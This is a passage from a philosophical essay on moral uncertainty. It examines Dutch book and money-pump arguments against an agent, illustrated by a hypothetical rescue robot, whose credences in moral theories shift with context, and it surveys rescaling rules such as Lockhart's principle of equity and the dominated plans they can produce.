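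The same reasoning covers more complicated schemes. Any bet that a conditionalizing agent will find fair after learning E has the same payoffs as a conditional bet that it finds fair now. The trader could therefore replace any series of bets over time with a set of bets made at the start. If the agent's starting credences obey the laws of probability, no such set guarantees a loss. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends both halves of the result to many cases in which the agent gave the evidence zero probability before learning it.

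Two agents can both lower their credence in U from 0.5 to 0.2 in the same context, even though only one of them can be exploited. Which one depends on their earlier conditional credences, that is, on whether they already regarded the context as evidence against U.

### Who would settle the bet?

The result of a cricket match settles a bet on it, but it is much less clear what would settle a bet on whether utilitarianism is true. In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) considers this and other objections to applying Dutch book arguments to moral claims, and argues that the case for obeying the laws of probability is about as strong for moral credences as for factual ones.

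Vallinder points out that some factual bets are as hard to settle as moral ones. For example, nobody will be around to check a prediction about how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died out. A critic might answer that we at least know what would make the prediction true. But we can imagine an agent betting on a moral claim just before God reveals whether it is true. The agent only needs to believe that God, or someone similarly reliable, will reveal this.

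A ticket is worth something only to an agent who thinks it might pay out. Alan Hájek lists unverifiable claims among the cases where betting prices and credences can differ. An agent that was sure nobody would ever settle whether utilitarianism is true might value the ticket at nothing in every context, even if its credence in utilitarianism changed.

The trader can profit without anyone finding out whether U is right. When the robot buys a ticket for 60p and sells it back for 13p, the trader keeps 47p and there is no ticket left to settle. Lewis's Dutch book requires someone to check whether there is an emergency, but not whether U is right.

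### Necessary truths and sure losses

Many philosophers think that general moral truths hold in every possible world, so if utilitarianism is right, it could not have been wrong. The Dutch book argument then seems to prove too much, because it would make everyone who is less than certain of the correct moral theory irrational. Suppose utilitarianism is necessarily true, and an agent with a credence of 0.5 in it sells a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if utilitarianism is true. The agent will have to pay out £1 in every possible world, so it appears to face a sure loss of 50p. If utilitarianism is necessarily false, an agent who buys the ticket for 50p appears to face the same sure loss.

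Factual claims raise the same problem. Vallinder imagines someone in the early nineteenth century betting that water is not H₂O. On a common philosophical view, water could not have been anything else, so the bet was bound to lose. But the bettor was ignorant of chemistry rather than incoherent.

Vallinder's solution is to adopt Mahtani's definition of a sure loss, which is based on logical consistency. A set of claims is logically consistent if some interpretation of its non-logical words makes every claim true. For example, someone who believes that all pencils are fish is mistaken but not inconsistent, because the claim would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. If they also believe that some pencil is not a fish, they are inconsistent, because no interpretation makes both claims true. Mahtani applies the same test to bets, so an agent's credences are incoherent if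 the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that together lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved.

Vallinder treats utilitarianism as the claim that one option is better than another if and only if it leads to greater happiness. We can reinterpret "better" and "leads to greater happiness" to make this claim true or false. This protects a morally uncertain agent who pays 50p for a ticket on either side, because the ticket wins under some interpretation, even if it could never pay out under the actual one.

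The robot loses 47p whatever "utilitarianism is right" means, because it has paid 60p for a ticket and sold the same ticket for 13p. In Lewis's Dutch book, too, the agent loses 15p whatever U and E mean. Mahtani's test therefore distinguishes being unsure of a necessary truth from putting two prices on the same claim, though the two might look alike from the outside.

However, the trader must define E carefully. Mahtani compares two people whose credences have the same values. Fred, a science student, has a credence of 0.7 in a hypothesis given a certain experimental result, and a credence of 0.2 that he will get that result. If he gets it, he will become overexcited and raise his credence in the hypothesis to 0.9. Delia has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy, and the same credence on the supposition that she will be 90 per cent confident of it by 10pm. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance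 that she will be drunk enough by then to be that confident. A bookmaker can use Lewis's method to take 4p from either of them, since the 0.2 rise in credence multiplied by the 0.2 chance of it is 0.04.

Fred loses under every interpretation, but Delia does not, because some of her bets are about her own future credence. If we reinterpret the word "credence" in those bets, they no longer match what the bookmaker sees at 10pm, and Delia can come out ahead. Mahtani thinks this is the right result, because it seems reasonable for Delia to distrust what she will believe when drunk. A trader who wants to show that the robot is incoherent should therefore define E by the robot's circumstances, such as having less than a minute to decide, and not by the drop in its credence.

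Even in Fred's case, Mahtani leaves open whether the book shows incoherence. The bookmaker has to know in advance how Fred would respond to the result, and it is debatable whether that disposition counts as part of his present state of mind. Conditionalization also seems to forbid forgetting. Someone who is certain today that they are having meatballs for dinner may, a year later, have a credence of only 0.1 that they had them that day, without being incoherent at any point. An agent that loses track of the arguments for utilitarianism when it is rushed might also be coherent, but prod lowers the robot's credence whether or not it has forgotten anything.

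### What if the value of money depends on the theory?

A betting price reveals a credence only if a pound is worth the same whether the bet wins or loses. Vallinder notes that this condition is especially doubtful for moral bets, since the same sum might be worth more if a purely utilitarian theory is right than if a purely egalitarian one is.

Suppose a pound matters twice as much if utilitarianism is right as it does if deontology is right. With a credence of 0.60 in utilitarianism, the robot's fair price p for the ticket is the one that balances the possible gain and loss:

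0.60 × 2 × (1 − p) = 0.40 × 1 × p

This gives a price of 75p. With a credence of 0.13, the price is about 23p. The prices no longer match the robot's credences, but the trader can still buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, and now makes about 52p.

The objection is stronger in the extreme case where money matters only if utilitarianism is right. The robot then has nothing to lose by buying the ticket, since it will lose the bet only if money doesn't matter. It will pay up to £1 in both contexts, so the gap between its prices disappears. The trader's profit therefore depends on the robot valuing money whichever theory is right.

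One could try to repair the argument by measuring the bets' stakes in utility, or how much the agent values each outcome, instead of money. But philosophers usually define utility through a theorem that derives an agent's utilities and probabilities together from its preferences. If we accept the theorem, we already have an argument that credences should obey the laws of probability, and the bets add little. Vallinder sees a further difficulty in the moral case, because the theorem would require us to treat all moral theories as comparable.

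### Bets as a test of beliefs

Vallinder prefers an answer from David Christensen, who argues that the problem with incoherent credences doesn't depend on betting. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (Christensen, 1996), he observes that there are no clever bookmakers who know our credences and can compel us to bet, so the prospect of losing money to one is a poor reason to change what we believe. He also denies that the problem is that incoherent credences lead to inconsistent preferences. Christensen imagines agents that have beliefs about the world but no preferences. They would never bet, but something would still be wrong with an agent that was more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow.

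On Christensen's reading, a credence sanctions certain bets as fair, meaning that it justifies evaluating them as fair, other things being equal. A person with a credence of 2/3 in a claim need not want to bet on it at 2 to 1. But if a person's credences sanction bets that add up to a sure loss, and someone can work this out from the credences alone, something is wrong with the credences.

Other things are often not equal, so Christensen later applied the argument to what he called simple agents, who care only about money and value every pound equally. Vallinder uses this version. A set of bets that is logically guaranteed to lose a simple agent money is bad by the agent's own standards, so if the agent's credences sanction each bet in the set, those credences are defective. A simple agent doesn't care how much a pound matters according to utilitarianism or deontology, so its price for a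 ticket on utilitarianism depends only on its credence in that theory.

The next step is to extend the conclusion to agents who care about things other than money. Christensen and Vallinder think this works because the simple agent's taste for money only revealed a fault already in its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against this. The simple agent's credences sanctioned the losing bets only in combination with its preferences, so the same credences might be faultless in an agent with different preferences.

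Someone might also object that a simple agent is irrational from the start, because it ignores its moral convictions when it bets. Vallinder replies that an agent can have moral beliefs, and be uncertain about them, while thinking that self-interest should always win in its decisions. Such an agent may not be admirable, but it is not irrational in the sense that matters here. Vallinder accepts that the argument will not persuade anyone who rejects this reply.

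Vallinder's argument is about credences held at a single time. It applies directly to a robot that has credences of both 0.13 and 0.60 in utilitarianism in the same corridor, but not to an agent whose credence changes between contexts, because that agent has only one price for a bet on utilitarianism at each moment.

Christensen suggests a way to close this gap. In his example, a diner has a credence of 0.9 in enjoying the evening if the group goes to a particular Thai restaurant, and a credence of 0.5 that it will go there. If the diner learns that the group is going there, the diner's credence in enjoying the evening will rise only to 0.8. With a $100 stake, Lewis's method costs the diner $5. Christensen points out that if the diner is truly committed to this updating rule, the bookmaker need not wait for the diner to learn where the group is going. The rule already sanctions a conditional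 bet on enjoyment at 0.8, while the diner's present conditional credence sanctions the same bet at 0.9.

We can do the same with the agent in Lewis's book. The trader asks it to agree now, before any emergency, to sell a ticket on U for 20p, with the deal cancelled if there is no emergency. The agent has then priced the same conditional ticket at both 50p and 20p, so it holds two conflicting attitudes at once.

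But this works only if the agent endorses its policy as the right way to respond to the evidence. Christensen's example of a mere disposition is someone who would become confident of a friend's success on hearing that the friend was trying to give up smoking. The confidence would come from an emotional reaction, and the person may see no reason to bet on the friend now. A moral agent might likewise know that it will lose faith in utilitarianism whenever it is rushed, and regard this as a weakness. It would then have no reason to agree to the 20p price in advance. The robot is easier to exploit if it treats its adjustment function as the correct method for setting its credences rather than a quirk of its design.

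Christensen is more cautious about this argument than about the one for credences held at a single time. Logic determines which beliefs are inconsistent with each other, but not how to revise them, so a conflict between a credence and a policy only loosely resembles a contradiction.

### Numbers that set no betting price

All these books assume that the robot's numbers are degrees of belief in a claim that is true or false. Vallinder explicitly assumes that moral claims are true or false, setting aside non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe facts. If there is no fact about whether utilitarianism is right, it is unclear what would make the ticket pay.

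The first part fails if the numbers are shares of a population, as they mostly are for Szabo and Modgil. If 60 per cent of those surveyed are utilitarians, the robot can be nearly certain of that figure and pay close to £1 for a ticket on it in any context. But the figure doesn't determine what the robot would pay for a ticket on utilitarianism being right, because the robot may think utilitarianism is almost certainly false or have no opinion on it.

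The same is true if the numbers measure how far the robot can rely on each of its calculations. It might have a credence of 0.13 that its utilitarian verdict on the insulin room is correct and 0.60 that its utilitarian verdict on the patient's room is correct. These are different claims, so the trader would need a different ticket for each. Suppose the robot sells the first ticket for 13p and buys the second for 60p. If it is right about the patient and wrong about the insulin, it collects £1 and finishes 53p ahead.

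## Paid swaps when preferences reverse between contexts

If the robot's numbers only measure how far it can rely on each calculation, a trader cannot use them to work out what the robot would pay for a ticket on utilitarianism. But the numbers still determine how the robot ranks the two rooms, and a trader who knows the ranking can charge it for changing rooms. This works whether the numbers are degrees of belief, shares of a population or "weights", and nobody has to find out which moral theory is right.

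According to *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, a money pump assumes that someone who prefers one option to another will pay at least a little to get it. The post argues that this assumption may fail, because a preference is also tied to hopes, fears and intentions, so someone might have one without being willing to pay. This matters less for the robot, because its rule can score "the patient's room, minus a fee" like any other option, and the robot pays if that option scores highest.

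### A round trip between two rooms

In the second version of the hospital case, act utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism both score the insulin room one point higher than the other room. Suppose the robot is assigned to the insulin room, and a trader can switch it to the other room for a fee of 0.4 at any time before it goes in.

With very little computing power, the robot scores the insulin room at 2.2 and the patient's room at 2.61. After the 0.4 fee, the patient's room would score 2.21, so the robot pays to swap. When it then gains access to a larger computer, its credences return to 0.6 and 0.4 for both rooms, and its score for the patient's room falls to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The trader offers to swap the rooms back for another 0.4. Staying would score 0.8 after the first fee, and swapping back would score 1.4 after both fees, so the robot pays again.

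| Result | Score with tight limits | Score without limits | Act utilitarianism | Two-level utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin room, no fee | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Patient's room, one fee | 2.21 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Insulin room, two fees | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

The robot has its original assignment and is 0.8 worse off according to both theories.

These sums assume that the longer calculation confirms the robot's forecast about the blockade, so the theories' numbers stay the same. They also assume that every theory gives the fee the same weight. If two-level utilitarianism gave it double weight, the fee would take about 0.75 off the score of the patient's room under tight limits, and the robot would refuse the first swap unless the trader charged less. If one theory gave the fee no weight, it would rank the start and the end equally, and the round trip would be a loss only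 under the other theory.

The middle row of the table is the worst outcome under both theories. Moving to the patient's room lowers the value by 1.4 under each theory, 1 for the room and 0.4 for the fee, and swapping back recovers 0.6. So the more serious mistake here is the single choice that goes against both theories. If the robot had the same credences in both rooms, it would not make that choice, and the trader would earn nothing.

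That remedy does not work when the theories disagree. In the first version of the case, we scored the insulin room at 10 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and the patient's room at 2 and 6. If the robot applies a credence of 0.13 in utilitarianism to both rooms, the patient's room leads by 4.18, but with a credence of 0.6, the insulin room leads by 2.4. A trader could therefore take nearly 6.58 from the robot by swapping the rooms and then swapping them back, even though the robot respects unanimity in each separate choice.

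### Why the trader needs two contexts

The trader cannot charge for a cycle of swaps within one context if the options stay the same, because each room then has a single score and scores cannot form a cycle. If the insulin room scores higher than the patient's room, and the patient's room scores higher than a third room, the insulin room must score higher than the third. Szabo and Modgil define a choice rule as one that puts all the actions in one consistent order. Even separate credences for each action do not produce a cycle, although they let a trader make 47p on tickets without leaving the corridor. The options must stay the same because adding one can change the scores of the others, as the wider tunnel did for the self-driving car.

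Some other rules allow cycles in a single context. Suppose an agent has a credence of one third in each of three theories. The first ranks A above B above C, the second ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. If the agent prefers whichever of two options is more likely to be better, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case with a credence of two thirds that the preferred option is better. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) gives this pattern, known as the Condorcet paradox, as one of several ways sensible people could develop cyclic preferences. A trader could money-pump this agent even if its credences never changed.

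### Ignoring later choices, or foreseeing them

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes two ways of neglecting one's later choices. A myopic agent treats each offer as if it were the only one it would receive. A naive agent compares whole plans but does not consider whether it will carry them out. A myopic robot therefore makes both swaps. A naive robot looks at all three results in the table, sees that the patient's room with one fee scores highest under tight limits, and pays for the swap intending to stay there. When the limits disappear, it compares the remaining results and swaps back. Both robots lose 0.8.

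A foresighted robot starts with the last offer and works backwards. It predicts that it would accept the swap back, so buying the patient's room now would leave it with the insulin room and two fees paid. That outcome scores 1.4, compared with 2.2 for refusing, so the robot refuses and pays nothing.

Rabinowicz showed that a trader can exploit foresighted agents with cyclic preferences by repeating every offer they refuse. In a sequence of three offers, such an agent knows that it will accept the last one whatever it is holding. Refusing earlier would only leave it one step behind in the cycle, with something it likes less, so it accepts all three. Repetition doesn't work on the robot, which refuses the offer in the corridor however many times the trader makes it, because it still expects to swap back later.

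But the foresighted robot would pay to restrict its later choices. If the trader offers an irreversible move to the patient's room for 0.4, the robot compares 2.21 with 2.2 and accepts. It avoids the round trip but ends up with the result that both theories rank lowest in the table.

The trader can also exploit the robot's foresight more directly, by starting it in the patient's room. The trader announces that once the limits are gone, the robot may move to the insulin room for free. The robot foresees that it will accept, since the insulin room will then score 2.2 and the patient's room 1.2. But at present the patient's room scores 2.61 and the insulin room 2.2, so the robot pays 0.4 to have the offer withdrawn, even though both theories favour the move. It could have stayed in the patient's room for free by declining the offer when it came.

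This arrangement resembles the dean's offer to end the matter at once for $20. A common objection to working backwards is that an agent who has just chosen irrationally has little reason to trust its own later choices. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that this objection does not arise when the recommended move always ends the sequence, as the robot's payment does here.

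### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends a different policy, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and follows it, even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. A resolute robot does not make the round trip, but which room it ends up with depends on when it plans. If it plans in the corridor, the best plan by its scores is to buy the patient's room and stay there. If it plans before the emergency, using its starting credences, it will keep the insulin room and refuse every offer.

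Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects to resolute choice under moral uncertainty because it is hard to see why a plan's value at one moment should have special authority later. Gustafsson also objects that a resolute agent would have to ignore moral evidence that arrives after it has made its plan. This second objection does not apply if the robot learned nothing about morality on the way.

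McClennen partly answers the question of authority. As *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains his view, the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolve when doing so is best for the two selves together. In the table, the robot without limits has no incentive to stay in the patient's room at 0.8 when it could swap back and get 1.4. But under both sets of scores, the insulin room with no fee is better than the insulin room with two fees. A plan to refuse the first swap could therefore suit both selves, and it lowers the score by only about 0.01 on the scale the robot uses in the corridor.

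The robot still has to refuse a swap that its scores favour. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six accounts of how a resolute agent could do this and rejects them all. The simplest is that the agent acts against its own preference. Gustafsson replies that if the preference already reflects everything the agent cares about, acting against it is irrational.

Alternatively, the agent could revise its preferences when it adopts the plan. The robot might rescore the rooms so that it no longer wants to swap, for example by going back to its starting credences. This protects the robot only by removing the ranking that made it exploitable, which Gustafsson takes to support the money-pump argument.

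Adopting the plan might instead make it impossible to do anything else. This is hard to believe of people, who can usually break their resolutions. A designer could lock a robot's assignment, but the lock would be an option that was not in the original problem, and whoever supplied it could charge for it.

Two further accounts appeal to a wish to be steadfast. One treats this wish as a separate, higher-order preference, but Gustafsson argues that it should already be part of the agent's overall preferences. The other does include it there, by treating whether the agent kept to its plan as part of the outcome. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for keeping the plan would raise the value of the insulin room to 2.3, so the agent would refuse the offer valued at 2.21. But the trader could then cut the fee to 0.2, which would raise the value of the patient's room to 2.41, above 2.3. Gustafsson's own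 objection is that an agent has no reason to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

On the last account, the agent should follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help the robot, because it prefers the swap.

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic. He accepts that resolute agents cannot be exploited, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he holds that the rationality of each action is assessed separately.

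### Small shifts and favourite theories

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness with one set of credences per context loses little if its credences differ only slightly between contexts. In the first hospital case, the insulin room's lead over the patient's room is 14c − 6, where c is the credence in utilitarianism. If c moves between 0.51 and 0.49, the insulin room stays ahead and the trader gets nothing. If c moves between 0.44 and 0.42, the ranking reverses, but the trader can take at most 14 × 0.02 = 0.28 per round trip.

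My Favourite Theory has no such limit. The robot follows utilitarianism alone at a credence of 0.51 and deontology alone at 0.49. If its credence is 0.49 and it starts with the insulin room, it will pay almost 6 to move to the patient's room, because deontology rates that room 6 points higher. When its credence rises to 0.51, it will pay almost 8 to move back. The trader takes nearly 14 in total, assuming again that both theories count the fees alike. The trader would take as much if the credence moved only between 0.499 and 0.501.

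The rule can also fail when credences change for good reasons. In one of Gustafsson's cases, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories is about to hear a new argument that will raise the credence of one of them to 0.51. The agent will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky one worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory recommends the risky option whichever theory the argument favours. If either theory is right, the chance that the argument will favour it is 0.51, so the risky plan has an expected value of 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 1 = 3.04. The risky plan is therefore worse than the safe plan on both theories.

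Maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends the safe option here. Gustafsson adds that this rule avoids this kind of failure in general only if the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories' units. A context that changed the exchange rate could make the agent vulnerable to the money pump again even if the credences stayed fixed, just as tripling deontology's numbers was enough to make the robot change rooms.

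### What the exploiter needs

To plan the round trip, the trader has to know how the robot will score the rooms in each context and which context will come first. The gap between the scores also limits each fee. In our example, the trader could have charged almost 0.41 for the first swap and almost 1 for the second.

The robot must also know the plan, or its losses may be due only to poor information. The trader takes a risk if the larger computer might show that the blockade will end soon, because the robot might then decide to stay with the patient.

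Asking the robot for its prices could mislead a trader who cannot inspect its scoring rule. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that the payments language models gave for exchanging two items did not match the difference between the items' stated values.

The trader also needs some control over events. The rooms must remain exchangeable until both swaps are complete, which is unlikely in a burning building, and no rival can be offering the same swaps for less. A trader who waits for the context to change might complete one round of swaps or none. A trader who supplied the robot's connection to the larger computer could switch that connection on and off, and would collect 8 in ten rounds.

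### Measuring the loss

Economists have a measure of how much a trader could take from an inconsistent shopper. Echenique and colleagues proposed the money pump index in 2011, and Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example that we can put in pounds. A shopper buys basket X for £11 when basket Y costs £8. Later, the shopper buys Y for £9 when X costs £7. The first purchase suggests that the shopper would pay at least £3 to exchange Y for X, and the second that they would pay at least £2 to exchange X for Y. The index divides the trader's possible profit by the shopper's spending on the two purchases:

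(3 + 2) / (11 + 9) = 0.25

So a trader could have taken a quarter of the money. Longer cycles work the same way, but there can be too many to check. Twenty-five purchases allow more than a trillion cycles of length ten, so Kader estimates the average by random sampling. In 26 weeks of grocery records from 494 households, 396 households made inconsistent choices, and their average index was about 6 per cent. No trader took this money, and the index does not show why a household's choices changed, so a sensible response to cold weather could count as an inconsistency.

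The robot's reversal has the same form as the shopper's, but we cannot simply substitute its scores for the prices. The largest possible profit from its round trip is about 1.41, or 29 per cent of the sum of the two winning scores. If we add 10 to every number the theories assign, the robot makes the same choices and pays the same fees, but the percentage falls to 6. A percentage is more meaningful if the fees come out of a fixed budget. If the robot had 20 units to spend, the two fees of 0.4 each would use up 4 per cent of them.

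## Linked choices that every theory would reject

An agent whose moral credences shift can stop traders profiting from it by refusing to deal, but it can still waste value through decisions it has to make even when no trader is present.

Suppose a rescue robot starts with a credence of 0.5 in theory A, a set of rules, and 0.5 in theory B, which is utilitarian. The morning emergency is rushed, so prod multiplies B's weight by 0.25 for every action. That leaves weights of 0.5 and 0.125, which scale to credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The afternoon emergency is unhurried but unfamiliar, so prod multiplies A's weight by 0.25 instead and the credences become 0.2 and 0.8, even though neither emergency is evidence about which theory is right.

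| | Option | Value under A | Value under B | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, credence 0.8 in A | P | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| | Q | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Afternoon, credence 0.2 in A | P′ | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| | Q′ | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |

The robot picks P in the morning and Q′ in the afternoon. If the value of the two choices simply adds up, the four possible plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Total under A | Total under B |
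|---|---|---|
| P and P′ | 13 | 0 |
| P and Q′ (the robot's choices) | 3 | 3 |
| Q and P′ | 10 | 10 |
| Q and Q′ | 0 | 13 |

The robot ends the day with 3 under each theory when it could have had 10 under each. Both of its choices respected unanimity, because the theories disagreed about each one.

Foresight stopped the robot from making the round trip between two rooms, but it does not help here. In the morning, the robot can predict that it will pick Q′ in the afternoon whatever it picks first. By its morning credences, P followed by Q′ scores 3 and Q followed by Q′ scores 2.6, so it still picks P.

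The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. In each emergency, the robot favours the theory under which less is at stake. If its credence in A were instead 0.2 in the morning and 0.8 in the afternoon, it would pick P′ and then Q, and get 10 under each theory. The robot picks P only when its credence in A is above 10/13 (about 0.77) and Q′ only when it is below 3/13 (about 0.23), so a moderate shift would do no harm in this example. With other payoffs, a smaller shift could also do harm, but the loss would be smaller. In mirror-image choices like these, an agent whose credence in A falls from c to 1 − c can miss a plan worth up to c/(1 − c) times as much as its own. This ratio is 4 for a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and about 1.04 for a fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

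The loss occurs even if the credences began as shares of a population rather than degrees of belief, since the people who hold A and the people who hold B both get 3 instead of 10. But it assumes that the theories' numbers are accurate. The utilitarian figure of 10 for Q may be a hasty estimate, so that the robot should expect the true figure to be only a quarter of that. If the rule-based figure of 10 for P′ is equally doubtful, Q and P′ together are worth only 2.5 under each theory, and the robot was right to choose P and Q′, which together are worth 3. A low weight can therefore reflect doubt about how much is at stake, but it wastes value if the 10s are sound.

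### Why fixed weights prevent the waste

An agent that uses the same positive weights in every decision never ends up with a dominated plan. Suppose it faces several decisions, and that its choice in one does not affect what is available in another. In each decision i, it picks the option xᵢ with the highest weighted total, using a weight w(t) for each theory t. Then for any other option yᵢ in that decision,

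Σₜ w(t) × t(xᵢ) ≥ Σₜ w(t) × t(yᵢ)

Let x be the agent's plan and y any other plan, and let t(x) and t(y) be their total values under theory t. If value adds up across decisions, we can add the inequalities for all the decisions to get

Σₜ w(t) × t(x) ≥ Σₜ w(t) × t(y)

If y were better than x under every theory, the right-hand side would be larger, which is impossible. If every weight is positive, the same argument rules out a plan that is better under one theory and equally good under the rest. An agent that gives a theory zero weight may miss such an improvement under that theory.

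The proof only requires that the weight on each theory, which is the agent's credence in the theory multiplied by its exchange rate, stays the same from one decision to the next. The theories' units need not be comparable in any deep sense. Someone who thinks every exchange rate between utilitarianism and deontology is arbitrary can still pick one and keep it.

Conversely, if the set of achievable totals is convex, every undominated plan is one that some fixed set of weights would have picked. Convex means that every weighted average of two achievable combinations of totals is also achievable. For plans at the extremes, some weights may have to be zero. Because value adds up across decisions, the same weights also pick the plan's option in each separate decision. So when the set is convex, an agent can avoid dominated plans only by acting as if its weights were fixed.

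Convexity fails when an agent can choose only among a few separate plans. Suppose three plans have values of 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10 on theories A and B. Neither extreme plan dominates the middle one, yet no weights select it, because its weighted average is always 4 and one of the others always has a weighted average of at least 5. If the agent can also toss a coin between the two extreme plans, and a lottery's value on each theory is the average value of its outcomes, the toss has a value of 5 on both theories and dominates the middle plan. Allowing all lotteries over the plans makes the set convex.

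Both results also assume that the value of several choices together is the sum of their separate values. Suppose an aid worker fills two crates, each with either vaccine or syringes. According to every theory, a crate of vaccine alone is worth 2 and a crate of syringes alone is worth 1, but one of each is worth 10. If the worker judges each crate separately, she sends two crates of vaccine, worth 4, even though the mixed pair is better according to every theory. She would make this mistake even with constant credences, or if she were certain of a single theory.

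### Scales that change with each decision

Some agents whose credences never change have a version of the same fault. In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested the principle of equity among moral theories, a way to compare theories that have no common unit. In each decision, the agent rescales the theories so that their best available options all have the same value, and so do their worst. It then maximizes expected choiceworthiness on the new scales.

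Suppose the robot follows this rule with a credence of 0.5 in each theory all day, and that each emergency now allows a compromise. In the morning the compromise is R, worth 1.6 under A and 5 under B:

| Morning option | Value under A | Value under B | A rescaled | B rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 1.6 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.517 |

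The robot picks R. The afternoon choice swaps the two theories' values, so the compromise R′ is worth 5 under A and 1.6 under B, and the robot picks that too. Its two choices total 6.6 under each theory, while Q and P′ together total 10 under each. With equal credences and no rescaling, it would have chosen Q and P′.

The rescaling has the same effect as a shift in credence. The morning rescaling divides A's numbers by 3 and B's by 10, so the robot chooses as it would with the original numbers and a credence of 10/13 in A. In the afternoon, it chooses as if that credence were 3/13.

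Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that the rule can lead to dominated courses of action, as it does here. A second objection is that it values the theories inconsistently, since 3 units of A count as much as 10 units of B in the morning, but 10 units of A count as much as 3 of B by the afternoon. Sepielli also finds the principle arbitrary, and objected in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) that it treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake.

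Someone who denies that theories share a scale can dismiss that earlier complaint, since on their view it makes no sense to say that B has more at stake than A. This reply doesn't work for the dominated plan, because we can see that 6.6 is less than 10 under A by comparing only A's own numbers.

Sepielli's remaining objection is that the ranking of two actions comes to depend on what else is available. An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, shows how. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether only human welfare counts or the welfare of all sentient creatures does. There are four applications:

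| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal. Without the rat experiment on the list, the disease project would score 0.70 under the equity rule and the cash 0.50, so the disease project would win. Adding the rat experiment, which nobody would fund, extends the all-creatures theory's scale down to −50 and shrinks the differences between the other three. The cash then scores about 0.93 and the disease project about 0.91, so the cash wins.

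Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scale using only options that no other option beats under every theory. This excludes the rat experiment and restores the grant to the disease project. But it doesn't help the robot, because P, Q and R all pass this test, as do their afternoon counterparts.

Other ways of rescaling have the same problem. Variance normalization, which MacAskill and colleagues favour, equalizes how widely each theory's values spread around their average. If we apply it to each emergency separately, it also picks R and R′. In the case that counted against My Favourite Theory, an agent is about to hear a new moral argument. Gustafsson shows that variance normalization, Lockhart's rule and the Borda rule, which scores each option by how many others it beats, all fail in that case too.

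### When a new option moves the credences

Like Lockhart's rule, the supererogation factor, illustrated earlier by the car in the tunnel, makes the agent's weights depend on the options. Lockhart's rule does this by changing the scales, whereas the supererogation factor changes the credences. Szabo and Modgil add that unexpected options might also affect how risk-averse an agent should be, and through that its credences in moral theories.

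One such change is enough to produce a dominated plan. Suppose an agent has equal credences in A and B and faces the choice between P and Q. An unexpected third option, worth 1 under A and 2 under B, appears and lowers the agent's credence in B to 0.2 for the whole decision. The agent picks P, although it would have picked Q without the third option. Later, with equal credences again, it picks an option worth 6 under B and nothing under A over one worth 5 under A and nothing under B. Its two choices total 3 under A and 6 under B, whereas Q and the other later option would have totalled 5 under A and 10 under B.

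As with Sally's holiday, the agent could record the effect of a new option in the choiceworthiness numbers and leave its credences alone.

### Rescaling over whole plans

All these failures come from making decisions one at a time, so an obvious remedy is to choose a whole plan. The equity rule then works for the robot. Each theory's totals across the day's plans run from 0 to 13, so the rescaling treats A and B alike and the robot picks Q and P′.

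An agent with shifting credences could also choose a plan, but, as with resolute choice, the result depends on when it plans. The morning credence of 0.8 in A favours P and P′, which are together worth 13 under A and nothing under B. The afternoon credences favour Q and Q′, which are together worth 13 under B and nothing under A. The starting credences of 0.5 favour Q and P′. As the theorem guarantees, none of these plans is dominated, but their values under each theory are very different.

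Gustafsson objects that planning makes the right choice depend on options that are no longer available. Suppose the robot has finished the morning's emergency and is choosing between P′, Q′ and R′. R′ is best if the robot applies the equity rule to this decision alone, but P′ is best if it applies the rule to the whole day, partly because of what it could have done that morning. Gustafsson finds it implausible that lost opportunities should matter to a conscientious agent.

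Gustafsson argues that anyone who refuses to compare theories must accept either this dependence or dominated plans. Suppose two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and an agent has slightly more credence in one theory. Without a common scale, nothing else about the case seems relevant, so the agent should follow that theory. If the agent always chooses this way, regardless of what has happened before, it can end up with a plan that both theories rank as worse in expectation than another available plan.

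An arbitrary but fixed exchange rate resolves this dilemma, because the agent can ignore options that are no longer available and still avoid dominated plans. But the agent must then treat the rate as meaningful when it decides, which the sceptics wanted to avoid.

### Bargaining between theories

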